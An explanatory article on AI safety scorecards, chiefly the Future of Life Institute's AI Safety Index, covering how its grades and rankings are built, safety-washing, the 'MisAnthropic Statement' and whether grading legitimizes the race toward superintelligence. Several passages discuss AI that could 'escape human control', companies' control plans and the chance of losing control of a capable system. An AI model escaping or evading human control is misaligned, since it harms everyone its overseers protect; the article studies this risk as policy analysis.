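# Favorable AI safety grades as safety-washing credentials

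## What AI safety scorecards grade, and what a rank leaves out

An AI safety scorecard is a published assessment that grades several AI developers on their safety practices by common criteria. Nonprofits and university groups produce them, mostly from what the companies disclose about themselves. One widely reported scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ranked first of nine companies in the Summer 2026 edition, with an overall grade of C+, or 2.66 points on a scale that runs to 4.3. FLI added that even the strongest performers "remain far from meeting adequate safety expectations."

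A company can truthfully say that it ranks first for safety even when the people who ranked it think its safety is inadequate. Safety-washing means presenting something as evidence of safety when it does not show that the product or company is safe, and a first-place rank with a mediocre grade could easily be used this way. Observers disagree about whether developers do use rankings this way, whether grading lends respectability to the race to build more capable AI, and whether public grades push companies to do better. All three disputes depend on what the grades measure.

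### How FLI arrives at a grade

FLI starts from 37 indicators, each a fairly narrow question about what a company does or discloses, and sorts them into six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators): tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and the part that outsiders play in the testing.
- Current harms (9): results on four collections of safety benchmarks, watermarking, user privacy, protection against users who strip out a model's safeguards, the record of serious incidents, and military use.
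- Safety frameworks (4): the quality of a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.
- Existential safety (4): plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities, monitoring of models inside the company, and safety research.
- Governance and accountability (4): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
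- Information sharing (10): publication of the standing instructions that steer a model, participation in voluntary codes, incident reporting, and positions on regulation. One of the ten indicators records whether the company answered FLI's own questionnaire.

FLI's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from research papers, benchmark results, news reports and system cards (the technical reports that developers release alongside a model). They also sent out a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it. Elon Musk's xAI, the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and the French company Mistral did not.

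The Future of Life Institute (FLI) concedes that its staff cannot verify the companies' claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. They also cannot always tell whether a company does little or only discloses little. The index leaves out some important practices. For example, FLI does not grade how well companies guard their model weights (the files that contain a trained model) against theft, because companies rarely disclose this.

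Seven outside experts graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance program at Oxford. For each domain in their field, the reviewers received a sheet with the evidence on all nine companies and a short scale defining the grades A, B, C, D and F, then gave each company a grade. FLI averaged the reviewers' grades into a score for each domain, then averaged the domain scores into an overall score. It keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

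FLI set no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer could treat a missing audit as decisive while another treated it as a detail. The governance grades give some idea of how much discretion this leaves. FLI's staff had scored the whistleblowing policies on 29 points, each from 0 to 10, and Anthropic (5.7), Google (5.6) and OpenAI (5.4) scored nearly the same. The reviewers, who also had information on the companies' legal structures and their handling of actual dissenters, gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. Similarly, Alibaba Cloud got a C- for current harms even though its model had the highest average on Stanford's HELM Safety, one of the benchmark collections.

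The full results for Summer 2026, from the Future of Life Institute, are as follows.

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
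| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Two passages by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) disagree with this table. One gives OpenAI a C+ overall instead of a C, and the other says that no company exceeds a C- on existential safety, although the best grade in the table is a D+. The table is probably more reliable, because FLI's detailed results for existential safety repeat the D+, and *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) also reports a C for OpenAI. The grading scale also differs slightly between the web page for FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which lists only plain letters with a maximum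 of 4.0 for an A, and the full report, which includes an A+ worth 4.3.

FLI appears to round scores down. Anthropic scored 2.66 and received a C+, which is worth 2.3, though it was 0.04 points short of the 2.7 for a B-. That small gap is a reason not to read much into the difference between one grade and the next.

The overall score is a compensatory average, meaning that a strong mark in one area makes up for a weak mark in another. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing is worth 3.3 points and its D+ for existential safety is worth 1.3, which average to 2.3, a C+. It is questionable whether openness about a model's instructions can make up for weak plans to keep a much more powerful model under control, but FLI's method implies that it can, up to a point, because each domain counts for one sixth of the total. The D+ is also fairly generous to the companies' plans. The reviewers found "no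 explicit safety strategy" at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and scored the three above the rest only for their research and their support of outside researchers.

### The top grade in four editions

FLI has published the index four times, and Anthropic has come first every time.

| Edition | Companies graded | First place | Top overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | Anthropic | C |
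| Summer 2025 (July) | 7 | Anthropic | C+ |
| Winter 2025 (December) | 8 | Anthropic | C+ |
| Summer 2026 (July) | 9 | Anthropic | C+ |

The United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert* dates the first edition to 11 December 2024, though FLI's own list of past editions gives November. OpenAI and Google DeepMind came next that year, both with a D+, and Meta failed. In the headline of its press release for the second edition, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), FLI said that all the companies were still falling short.

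Anthropic scored 2.67 in the third edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and 2.66 in the following summer's edition, even though all six of its domain grades changed. Its grade for risk assessment fell from B to C+ and its grade for information sharing from A- to B+, while the other four each rose by one step.

Comparisons across editions also need some care because the reviewers and indicators change. Between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, FLI went from eight reviewers to seven, one of them new, and added two indicators on incidents and military use. A company's score can therefore shift by a few hundredths, perhaps more, even if its practices stay the same.

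### Why first place is compatible with any grade

FLI's index gives each company an absolute grade and a relative ranking, and most of the trouble comes from confusing the two. The grade measures a company against a fixed standard, regardless of how the others score. The ranking shows only a company's place among those graded, not the level any of them reached. FLI instructs its reviewers to grade by absolute standards, and the ranking comes from sorting the companies by score.

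If *s* stands for a company's score, the rank of company *i* is

rank(*i*) = 1 + the number of companies *j* with *s<sub>j</sub>* > *s<sub>i</sub>*.

Only comparisons between scores enter the formula. Subtract two points from every company, or halve all the scores, and every rank stays where it was. Take three imaginary companies on FLI's scale, in three different states of the industry:

| | Strong industry | Middling industry | Poor industry |
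|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 4.1 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Company B | 3.8 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Company C | 3.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |

Company A ranks first in every column, but its marks are almost perfect in the first column and failing in the last. Someone who knows only that A came first cannot tell which column matches reality. The phrase "best in class" has the same problem, because a company can be the best in a group where none is good enough.

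Turning a score into a verdict requires a pass mark, the lowest grade that counts as adequate. With a pass mark of 3.0, all three companies pass in the strong industry and none passes in the other two industries, regardless of rank.

The index includes real cases much like the toy example. Alibaba Cloud ranked last of eight companies in Winter 2025 with 0.98 points and sixth of nine in Summer 2026 with 0.87. It rose two places despite its lower score because xAI and DeepSeek lost far more points. Z.ai ranked fifth in both editions, though its score fell from 1.12 to 0.88. Either company could have published an accurate but quite misleading announcement by citing only its rank.

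A ranking is still useful to a customer choosing a supplier or an engineer choosing an employer. They have to pick from the companies that exist, and the gap between Anthropic's 2.66 and Mistral's 0.33 is large enough to matter. But the order is nearly irrelevant to a regulator deciding whether any of the nine companies should release its next model.

A ranking also does not show failings that every company shares. FLI looked for independent expert reviews of the accuracy and quality of each developer's own tests for dangerous capabilities, and found none at any of the nine companies. It also found no human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much a model helps people do something harmful, for any of the flagship models it assessed. Anthropic had run such trials on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, but not on Opus 4.7, the model assessed for this edition. Gaps like these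 can lower every company's absolute grade, but they cannot move the leader out of first place, because no competitor does better on them.

### Does FLI name a pass mark?

The scorecard gave reviewers scales for risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, and governance, and none of them labels a grade "adequate" or "acceptable." Each scale describes the five letter grades in one line apiece. For risk assessment, an A requires state-of-the-art evaluations, strong independent review and "no serious harm potential." A B means robust assessments with serious harms "well-controlled," and a C means partial assessments with serious harms "mostly controlled." A D means the harms are poorly controlled, and an F means there is no credible assessment. For existential safety, a B means a strategy likely to prevent catastrophic risks, a C means a basic strategy with few measurable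 safeguards, and a D means vague or incomplete plans.

FLI does call an F a failing grade, which by the usual logic of school marks would make a D- a pass. It clearly does not intend that reading, given what it wrote about the leaders being far from adequate. From that remark one can infer that the bar lies somewhere above a C+. How far above is hard to say. In risk assessment a B sounds like a plausible minimum. In existential safety I would not expect everyone to agree,

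 since a strategy that is merely likely to prevent a catastrophe still leaves a real chance of one.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and new state laws in California, New York and Illinois could serve as a pass mark. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) set out the relevant provisions next to many indicators, but told reviewers that these were context and did not prescribe grading thresholds. In the previous edition, FLI went a little further and reported that companies' practices fell below the bar set by emerging standards, including the European code, but it did not tie that finding to a letter grade.

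Readers therefore apply their own standard for what counts as a pass. Many Americans know a C+ from school as an unimpressive grade that still earns credit for the course, and the letter alone gives them no reason to read it differently on a safety scorecard.

### Other scorecards

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose about the data, computing power and labor behind a model, about the model itself, and about its use. In the first edition, in October 2023, Meta's Llama 2 came first with 54 points out of 100. IBM scored 95 in the December 2025 edition, so high scores are attainable. But because the index grades openness, a developer could earn a high score by thoroughly documenting a dangerous model.

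SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, rates companies' published safety frameworks on how well they identify risks, set measurable thresholds, plan countermeasures and assign responsibility. Anthropic scored highest in the July 2025 ratings, with 35 percent, and SaferAI updated the ratings again in July 2026. The ratings mainly cover written policy, and a company may do more or less than its policy promises.

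AI Lab Watch was largely the work of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed what leading developers were doing to avert catastrophic risks, including their safety research and testing for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic ranked first there too, but scored well short of full marks. Stein-Perlman stopped updating the site in September 2025.

Anthropic ranked first with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, but the three scorecards share some of their material. FLI took its safety-framework indicators from SaferAI, which also shared its underlying evidence, and based its list of companies' safety research on one by Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch. FLI's reviewers did their own scoring, so the agreement still counts for something, though less than if the three raters had worked from separate evidence.

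## The view that a top ranking is passed off as proof of safety

When asked whether its models are safe, Anthropic can answer that three separate raters have ranked it first, though none of them concluded that the models are safe. Critics call this sort of answer safety-washing, a term older than any of the scorecards.

### Origin of the term

Adam Scholl proposed the term "safetywashing" in *Safetywashing*, a July 2022 post on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. Scholl modeled it on greenwashing and opened with the example of Chevron, an oil company that owns a small butterfly preserve in southern California and spends far more on advertising it than on maintaining it. Money and attention were flowing into AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Scholl expected this to tempt people into presenting their projects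 as more helpful to alignment than they were. Scholl did not accuse all of them of lying, and acknowledged that greenwashing often does some good and that some of the people behind it sincerely care about the environment.

In a 2024 paper also titled *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues gave the word a narrower, measurable sense. They suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. To check, they combined dozens of language models' results on ordinary capability tests into one score per model, using the weighted sum that best captures how the models differ. For each safety benchmark, they then measured how closely its ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability. The two rankings matched closely for several well-known benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A developer could raise such a score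 by training a larger model, then announce progress on safety without having done any safety work.

Scholl's version of safety-washing concerns the gap between a company's image and its conduct, so a company that is as safe as it looks cannot be guilty of it. Ren and colleagues ask instead whether the evidence supports the claim of safety. By that standard, a company that offers first place as proof of safety is safety-washing even if its models are safe, because it would have the same rank if they were not.

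### False claims, omissions and over-reading

Suppose a company ranks first with a C+. It could falsely claim that FLI has found its models safe. It could truthfully say "We rank first in the AI Safety Index" but leave out the grade and FLI's remark about adequacy. Or it could report the rank, the grade and the full remark, and a journalist or customer might still conclude that the company must be safe.

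Anyone can expose the false claim by opening the scorecard. An omission is harder to judge, because whether it misleads depends on what the audience already knows. Researchers who have read the index lose nothing from a bare "we came first", but a retiree deciding whether to buy shares is missing nearly everything that matters. If the company's statement is complete and people read too much into it, the company has hardly misled them, although it may still profit.

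A critic needs only the announcement and the scorecard to show that the announcement left something out, but showing that the audience read too much into the claim would require asking them what they took it to mean.

### How a C+ becomes a credential

In summer 2026, FLI gave Anthropic a C+, the highest of nine grades, and found that even the best companies are far from adequate. This finding becomes a credential when people repeat the top ranking and leave out the rest. Different people can each leave out a part without anyone lying.

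One way to shorten a safety result is to report the rank without the grade. The shortened claim is still true, but first place sounds conclusive, whereas a C+ would make people wonder why it wasn't a B.

"Safer than its rivals" can also become "safe." An exchange from September 2026 shows how easily a comparison gets dropped. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives." A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry." City AM's headline, *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, left out "some of the" and "in the industry." The exchange didn't involve a scorecard, but a ranking can lose its comparison group in the same way. The spokesperson had also answered an absolute charge with a relative claim, since a company can have strong safeguards by industry standards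 and still be gambling with lives.

FLI's overall grade averages six domains, so Anthropic's C+ hides a D+ for existential safety. If FLI instead graded each company by its weakest domain, so that strengths elsewhere couldn't offset a serious weakness, Anthropic would get a D+ and share first place with OpenAI. Google DeepMind would get a D and the other six companies an F. That rule would ignore everything a company does well. Still, Anthropic is alone in first place partly because FLI chose to average, and the rank alone doesn't show this.

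A top ranking also sounds more impressive when more companies are graded. FLI graded six companies in 2024 and nine in 2026. Mistral, the newcomer in the latest edition, scored lowest. The table uses the Summer 2026 scores and changes only which companies count toward the average.

| Companies counted | Average score | Anthropic's lead over the average |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2.32 | 0.34 |
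| All except Mistral | 1.39 | 1.27 |
| All nine | 1.27 | 1.39 |

Anthropic's conduct is the same in every row, yet its lead over the average quadruples. FLI has good reason to grade more companies, because people use their models too. But a claim to be "well above the industry average" means less as more low-scoring companies enter the average.

People also keep repeating claims about a grade after it is out of date. FLI stopped collecting evidence for the Summer 2026 edition on 3 June, so the grade doesn't reflect anything Anthropic did in the five and a half months before its shares began trading. A slide from early 2026 might still show the B for risk assessment that Anthropic earned in the winter edition, although reviewers lowered it to a C+ in the summer. Someone who reads "top-rated for safety" without a date cannot tell which edition it refers to, or whether a newer one exists.

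### The attack on Anthropic's branding

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading. CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, was also an author of the paper by Ren and colleagues.

The statement says Anthropic warns that recursively self-improving AI, meaning AI that does the work of building better AI, could "concentrate power and escape human control," yet "races to build it first." It also says the company "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it has quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that serves its interests. It ends by declaring that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and calling on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good."

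The organizers explain in a preamble why they single out Anthropic. They grant that its rivals are also racing to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, but write that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation to further its commercial and political ambitions.

The date fit the complaint about investors. Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), the largest ever, raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the CAIS newsletter. Hours before trading began, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told an audience at the Nasdaq that the company was unlike other technology companies, largely because of its "safety-first" culture, as Nolan reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026).

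The signers agree on little else about AI. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, found that they include safety researchers, AI ethicists, open-source advocates and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. The psychologist Steven Pinker signed, as did the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and several winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Signers from the industry include Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos, and the leaders of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, both signed. Hiscott and Hendrycks counted more than 1,000 names by 24 November.

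The range of signers makes the statement hard to dismiss as the grievance of one faction. It also limits what we can infer from a signature, since an accelerationist and a pause campaigner can both dislike Anthropic's branding while holding opposite views on how dangerous its models are. Many of the most decorated signers won their prizes for work unrelated to AI safety, so their signatures are more useful as a sign of public distrust than as a technical assessment.

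The Center for AI Safety made three charges against Anthropic in its press release *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). According to Constantin, it charged that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while pitching it to investors as a core advantage, that in February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The lobbying charge followed a leak in October, when *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than a competing proposal, the FRONTIER Act, and argued that it might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some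 ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Even on that milder reading, the draft fits poorly with the image of a company that pushes for tough rules against its own interest.

The statement criticizes branding in general. Neither it nor its preamble mentions a scorecard, an index or a grade, so it is no evidence that rankings built the brand. The brand existed before FLI published its first index at the end of 2024. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly, and according to Nolan the company had a safety team before it had a product. A ranking may reinforce such a reputation or protect it from doubt, but a critic who claims this needs cases in which someone cited the ranking as proof.

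### Other critics of the image

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, criticizes Anthropic for nearly the opposite reason that CAIS does. Khlaaf says that since its first safety policy, Anthropic has worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about harm from existing products, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Criminals have used Claude for fraud and in attempts to write malware. In Khlaaf's view, the company marketed itself with a "veneer of safety" and is now dropping it because it no longer serves the company's interests.

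FLI's reviewers saw the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They gave Anthropic a B- for current harms, the best grade among the nine companies, and the lowest of its own grades for existential safety. Critics of Anthropic's image therefore disagree about what it conceals. Khlaaf's prediction that the company would drop the image also looks premature, given Amodei's speech at the Nasdaq.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources, *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarizes another critic's case, which starts from Anthropic's own writings. The company had committed to "sound the alarm" if the evidence about controlling AI turned bad, but the critic found no clear account of how it would decide to stop building larger models. The critic also reports that Anthropic put non-disparagement clauses into severance agreements, concealed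 them, and backed off only after the public had criticized OpenAI for something similar. Such clauses make a good reputation weaker evidence of safety, because some of the people best placed to contradict it have agreed not to criticize the company.

### Can FLI's leaders consistently sign?

Four months after FLI ranked Anthropic first, three of FLI's leaders signed the statement: founder and chair Max Tegmark, president and chief executive Anthony Aguirre, and chief government affairs officer Jason Van Beek.

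The two positions are consistent, since a company can outscore every rival and still lack an adequate score, as FLI said of the top-ranked companies.

It is less obvious why they would denounce the company with the best score when three others failed outright. The preamble points to Anthropic's image, and the charge can be read as being about the gap between how safe a company claims to be and how safe it is. That gap is smaller for a company that gets an F but promises little than for one that gets a C+ and presents itself as the responsible one. On this reading, Anthropic can be the worst offender even though it has the best score.

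But the statement goes beyond the gap, because "reckless" describes conduct, and by FLI's grades the other eight companies' conduct is worse. Someone who reads only the statement could easily conclude that Anthropic is more dangerous than its competitors because it is more careless, which the index contradicts. The statement omits Anthropic's rank, just as a press release can cite the rank and omit the grade. The preamble does mention that rivals are racing too, but not that FLI scored them lower.

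The signatures may also somewhat reduce FLI's credibility as an evaluator. Outside reviewers set the grades, but FLI's staff choose the indicators and collect the evidence, and its chair and chief executive have now publicly taken a side on one of the companies. If Anthropic drops to second place in the next edition, its supporters could easily attribute the drop to bias at FLI.

### Anthropic's reply and its defenders

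Anthropic describes its emphasis on safety as a strategy for changing the industry. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top on safety." It hopes to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and to make safety "something on which AI companies compete." Nolan's article appeared ten days after the statement, but the spokesperson does not mention the statement in the quoted remarks.

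A company that sincerely wants to compete on safety has to do some safety branding, because customers and employees cannot reward the most careful company unless they know which one it is. Defenders could also fairly complain that critics treat "safety-first" as a claim about results when it describes a priority. A company can honestly put safety first and still fail to achieve it, as a hospital can put patients first and still lose many of them.

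Anthropic can also say that it never hid the danger. It warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," and few companies give prospective shareholders such a warning. A spokesperson told City AM that the company had always been open about the "unprecedented risks" and pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology. This is a good reply to the charge that Anthropic conceals the risks of AI, but a weaker one to the charge of safety-washing, because a warning about advanced AI in general does not show investors how well Anthropic handles it. The warning may also help the brand, since people who are more frightened of the technology will be more likely to want a careful company in charge of it.

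Another defense is that someone will build superhuman AI anyway. Coxon, who rejects this defense, described it when resigning. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but believe that no rival would act as responsibly and that Anthropic therefore has the best chance of working out how to build such AI safely (Fortune, 2026).

If either Anthropic or a less careful rival is bound to get there first, the world is better off with Anthropic in front whenever that makes catastrophe less likely than it would be with the rival in front, even if the chance is still 20 percent. On that assumption, a relative ranking is the right kind of evidence. But if governments could slow or stop the race, the risk with Anthropic in front would also have to be lower than the risk in a world where they did, and ranking companies against one another doesn't measure that second risk.

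Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a signer of the statement, focuses on this assumption. Writing as So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares calls the hope of racing more safely than the competition an "excuse." Soares has no confident answer about whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if one can do it more safely than others, but argues that a company that takes on this role has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that seem to force it. On this view, being ahead of the competition does little to justify Anthropic's role, and the company would have to show that it is doing everything it can to end the competition.

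Mowshowitz's position is somewhere between the two camps. The essay credits Anthropic with bold stands, including some that hurt the company, and with a safety culture that is relatively strong but still inadequate. Mowshowitz writes that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the moment requires. If care and competent operations are enough to make advanced AI safe, Anthropic is not far off, but if the problem is much harder, its lead over the others hardly matters.

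### When the comparison is fair

A comparison of companies is a fair answer for someone who has to choose one of them, but it misleads someone who could also choose none. The three audiences that the statement names for Anthropic's branding differ in whether they have to choose one.

A ranking helps an engineer who has already decided to work for a frontier developer, but an engineer who is still deciding whether to enter the industry needs to know how safe the best employer is. Most investors are like the undecided engineer because they can invest outside AI. A ranking is least useful to the public, the largest of the three audiences, because most of its members have no choice to make. A catastrophe caused by Claude would harm even people who have never used it, and knowing that other companies are worse would not protect them.

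A company can check whether its claim to a top ranking is misleading by adding the context it left out and asking whether the listener would then decide differently. "We rank first of nine, with a C+, and the rater considers all nine inadequate" would probably not change the mind of a business that has already decided to buy a chatbot, but it might well change the mind of a legislator who is considering whether developers need stricter rules.

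Even among the companies on the list, the best practices need not mean the least danger. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers Adler knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed." That is secondhand and comes without a count, and Adler co-founded an organization that sets safety benchmarks of its own. But the opinion is compatible with first place in the index. The danger from a company depends on two things:

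danger = (chance that it builds an AI capable of catastrophe) × (chance that it loses control of that AI)

A careful company in the lead might have a 50 percent chance of building such an AI and a 10 percent chance of then losing control of it, for an overall risk of 5 percent. A careless company far behind might have a 2 percent chance of building one and a 50 percent chance of then losing control, for an overall risk of 1 percent. The leader would deserve the better safety grade but still be five times as dangerous. FLI's six domains mostly concern the chance of losing control. A company that is ahead on capability could therefore top the index every year and remain the one that worries researchers most.

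## The view that grading developers legitimizes the race itself

Care may be the wrong thing to grade if the most careful company can also be the most dangerous one. Some critics of the AI industry go further and argue that anyone who grades how carefully a company builds superintelligence has already accepted that the company should be allowed to build it. Even a scorecard that was accurate, harsh and always quoted in full would rate how carefully companies do something that these critics think no company should do.

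The objection contains three independent claims: grading may make the race look normal, give governments a reason to wait before restricting it, and send talent and goodwill to the least bad competitor. Few of the critics discuss scorecards directly. They mostly write about Anthropic or about companies' own safety policies, so applying their arguments to grades takes some inference.

A commenter raised this objection on *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, the post that launched Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard. The commenter observed that the site made OpenAI and Anthropic look like the "least-bad options" because of their activities, but thought that "their place in the ecosystem is just really bad for safety." Google has many other sources of revenue, and the value of its AI staff's stock depends mostly on them. OpenAI and Anthropic have little to fall back on if they lose the race, a pressure that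 a checklist of safety practices doesn't capture.

The commenter raised this as something confusing, not as a settled view, and Google's record since then gives it mixed support. According to the Future of Life Institute, the first version of Google DeepMind's safety framework promised to pause development if safeguards fell behind. The second version said only that the company "may" pause, and the third dropped the provision, so having other revenue evidently doesn't take a company out of the race.

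### Making the race look normal

People usually grade activities that society has already accepted. A city gives restaurants hygiene grades because nearly everyone agrees that there should be restaurants. When scientists think an activity should not happen, they tend to condemn it instead. *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*, a LessWrong post, compares the treatment of AI companies with that of He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who edited the genes of human embryos that were then born as babies. He Jiankui met far more hostility from the scientific elite than AI companies do, and the post credits that hostility with a much faster international reaction. The post argues that leniency toward AI companies "forestalls stronger reactions" because it keeps similar norms from forming around AI training.

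But the post proposes that the AI Safety Index and similar scorecards penalize companies that publish no safety framework or fail to disclose incidents. It says campaigners for an international pause should demand stricter evaluation of the companies' safety testing. It also speaks favorably of PauseAI US and of ControlAI, another campaign group. At least one supporter of a pause, then, thinks harsher grades would help the cause.

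The best evidence that grading normalizes the race comes from FLI's own grading sheets. The Future of Life Institute describes its existential safety domain as a test of "preparedness for managing extreme risks" from future systems. The main indicator starts from the fact that the companies want to build superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. It then lists what a responsible company would have:

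- a research agenda that is very likely to solve the problem of controlling such systems
- clear criteria for halting development
- defenses against theft by terrorists or hostile states
- a plan for governing superintelligence and sharing its benefits if it replaces human workers

On the grading scale, an A requires a "comprehensive, evidence-based strategy with quantitative safeguards." The scale does not mention a decision not to build. It allows an F for a company that "increases catastrophic-risk exposure." A strict reviewer could apply that description to anyone in the race, but the panel as a whole did not apply it to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

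FLI's rule for choosing companies is harder to defend against this objection. It grades companies that have deployed the most capable models, or that did so in the past and still invest in new ones. A developer that gave up frontier AI would eventually drop out of the index. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when FLI chose the companies for the Summer 2026 edition, but FLI kept it "in recognition of its sustained investment toward superintelligence-level research." The rule is sensible in that an index of dangerous developers doesn't need to cover harmless ones, but it also means that the top grade always goes to the most careful company still in the race, and readers never see one rewarded for leaving it.

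### A reason for governments to wait

A legislator who would rather not regulate AI can point out that the companies have safety policies and that independent experts already check them. Critics first raised this concern about the policies. They objected that Anthropic, by calling its safety framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, took for granted that there is a responsible way to scale. They also feared that governments would accept voluntary policies as good enough for now. In 2024 Anthropic opposed parts of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, arguing that best practices were too immature for a state to enforce before harm had occurred. Critics saw this as a request to let the company develop its own standards instead.

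A good grade could strengthen such an argument by adding an outsider's approval to the company's own policy. But the critics' evidence is about policies and lobbying, and a company can lobby just as well without a grade.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also marks companies down for leaving existential safety to the state. Its recommendations to Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek describe full deference to government guidance as "complete passivity." Someone who thinks only governments should decide whether anyone builds superintelligence might find this backward, because it treats having a private plan as part of responsible conduct. FLI has a reasonable answer in this case, since by its account China has no binding national rules that explicitly address frontier AI risks, and a company that defers to the government therefore has very little to follow.

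A legislator could cite FLI's index as a reason to wait only by ignoring its panel, which concluded that the credibility of frontier AI safety can no longer depend on self-governance and called for outside verification and a minimum standard of practice. The panel named two legal tools, the independent audits required in Illinois and the European Union's AI Act, and warned that they would matter only if governments rigorously enforced them.

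### Talent and goodwill for the least bad company

Critics of Anthropic's founders say that concern for safety has repeatedly sped up the race. In this account, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, which Google had bought, and Anthropic's founders later distrusted OpenAI. Each time, people worried about the leading company started another competitor, which safety-minded engineers and donors helped to grow.

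Before founding Anthropic, Dario Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. Several of his co-founders worked on the 2020 scaling laws paper, which showed that language models improve predictably with size, data and computing power. The critics argue that other companies learned from such publications how to catch up. They make a similar argument about training models on human feedback, a technique that Amodei and colleagues developed partly for safety. It made the models better behaved, and therefore much easier to sell. If the critics are right, some of the work that earns a company credit for safety also speeds up the race.

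A scorecard could sustain this cycle if each new group of engineers used it to decide which company deserves their work. But the scorecard can't have started the cycle, because Anthropic's reputation is older than the index. Anyone who blames grades for the flow of talent would have to show that the grades added to that reputation.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) share some of this worry. FLI's findings on risk assessment include the criticism that companies are "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" although the differences are marginal for the largest risks. Its evidence sheet on existential safety adds that Anthropic "has arguably become the leading driver of the superintelligence race," because it had the strongest model at the time, Mythos, and emphasized recursive self-improvement. An engineer who looks only at the table of grades will see that Anthropic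 came first, but won't learn about its part in driving the race.

Driving the race doesn't seem to lower a company's grade much. Anthropic and OpenAI each had a D for existential safety in the Winter 2025 edition and a D+ the following summer. In between, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally, and several reviewers described both companies as racing toward recursive self-improvement. The small rise could easily come from the change in the panel, so I wouldn't call it a reward for racing. But a method that heavily penalized racing should have lowered the grades.

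### Would straight As make the race acceptable?

Suppose a developer earned an A in every domain. People who would then accept its racing for superintelligence think the trouble with the race is poor safety practice, which a scorecard can measure, while those who would still object think a scorecard leaves out something essential.

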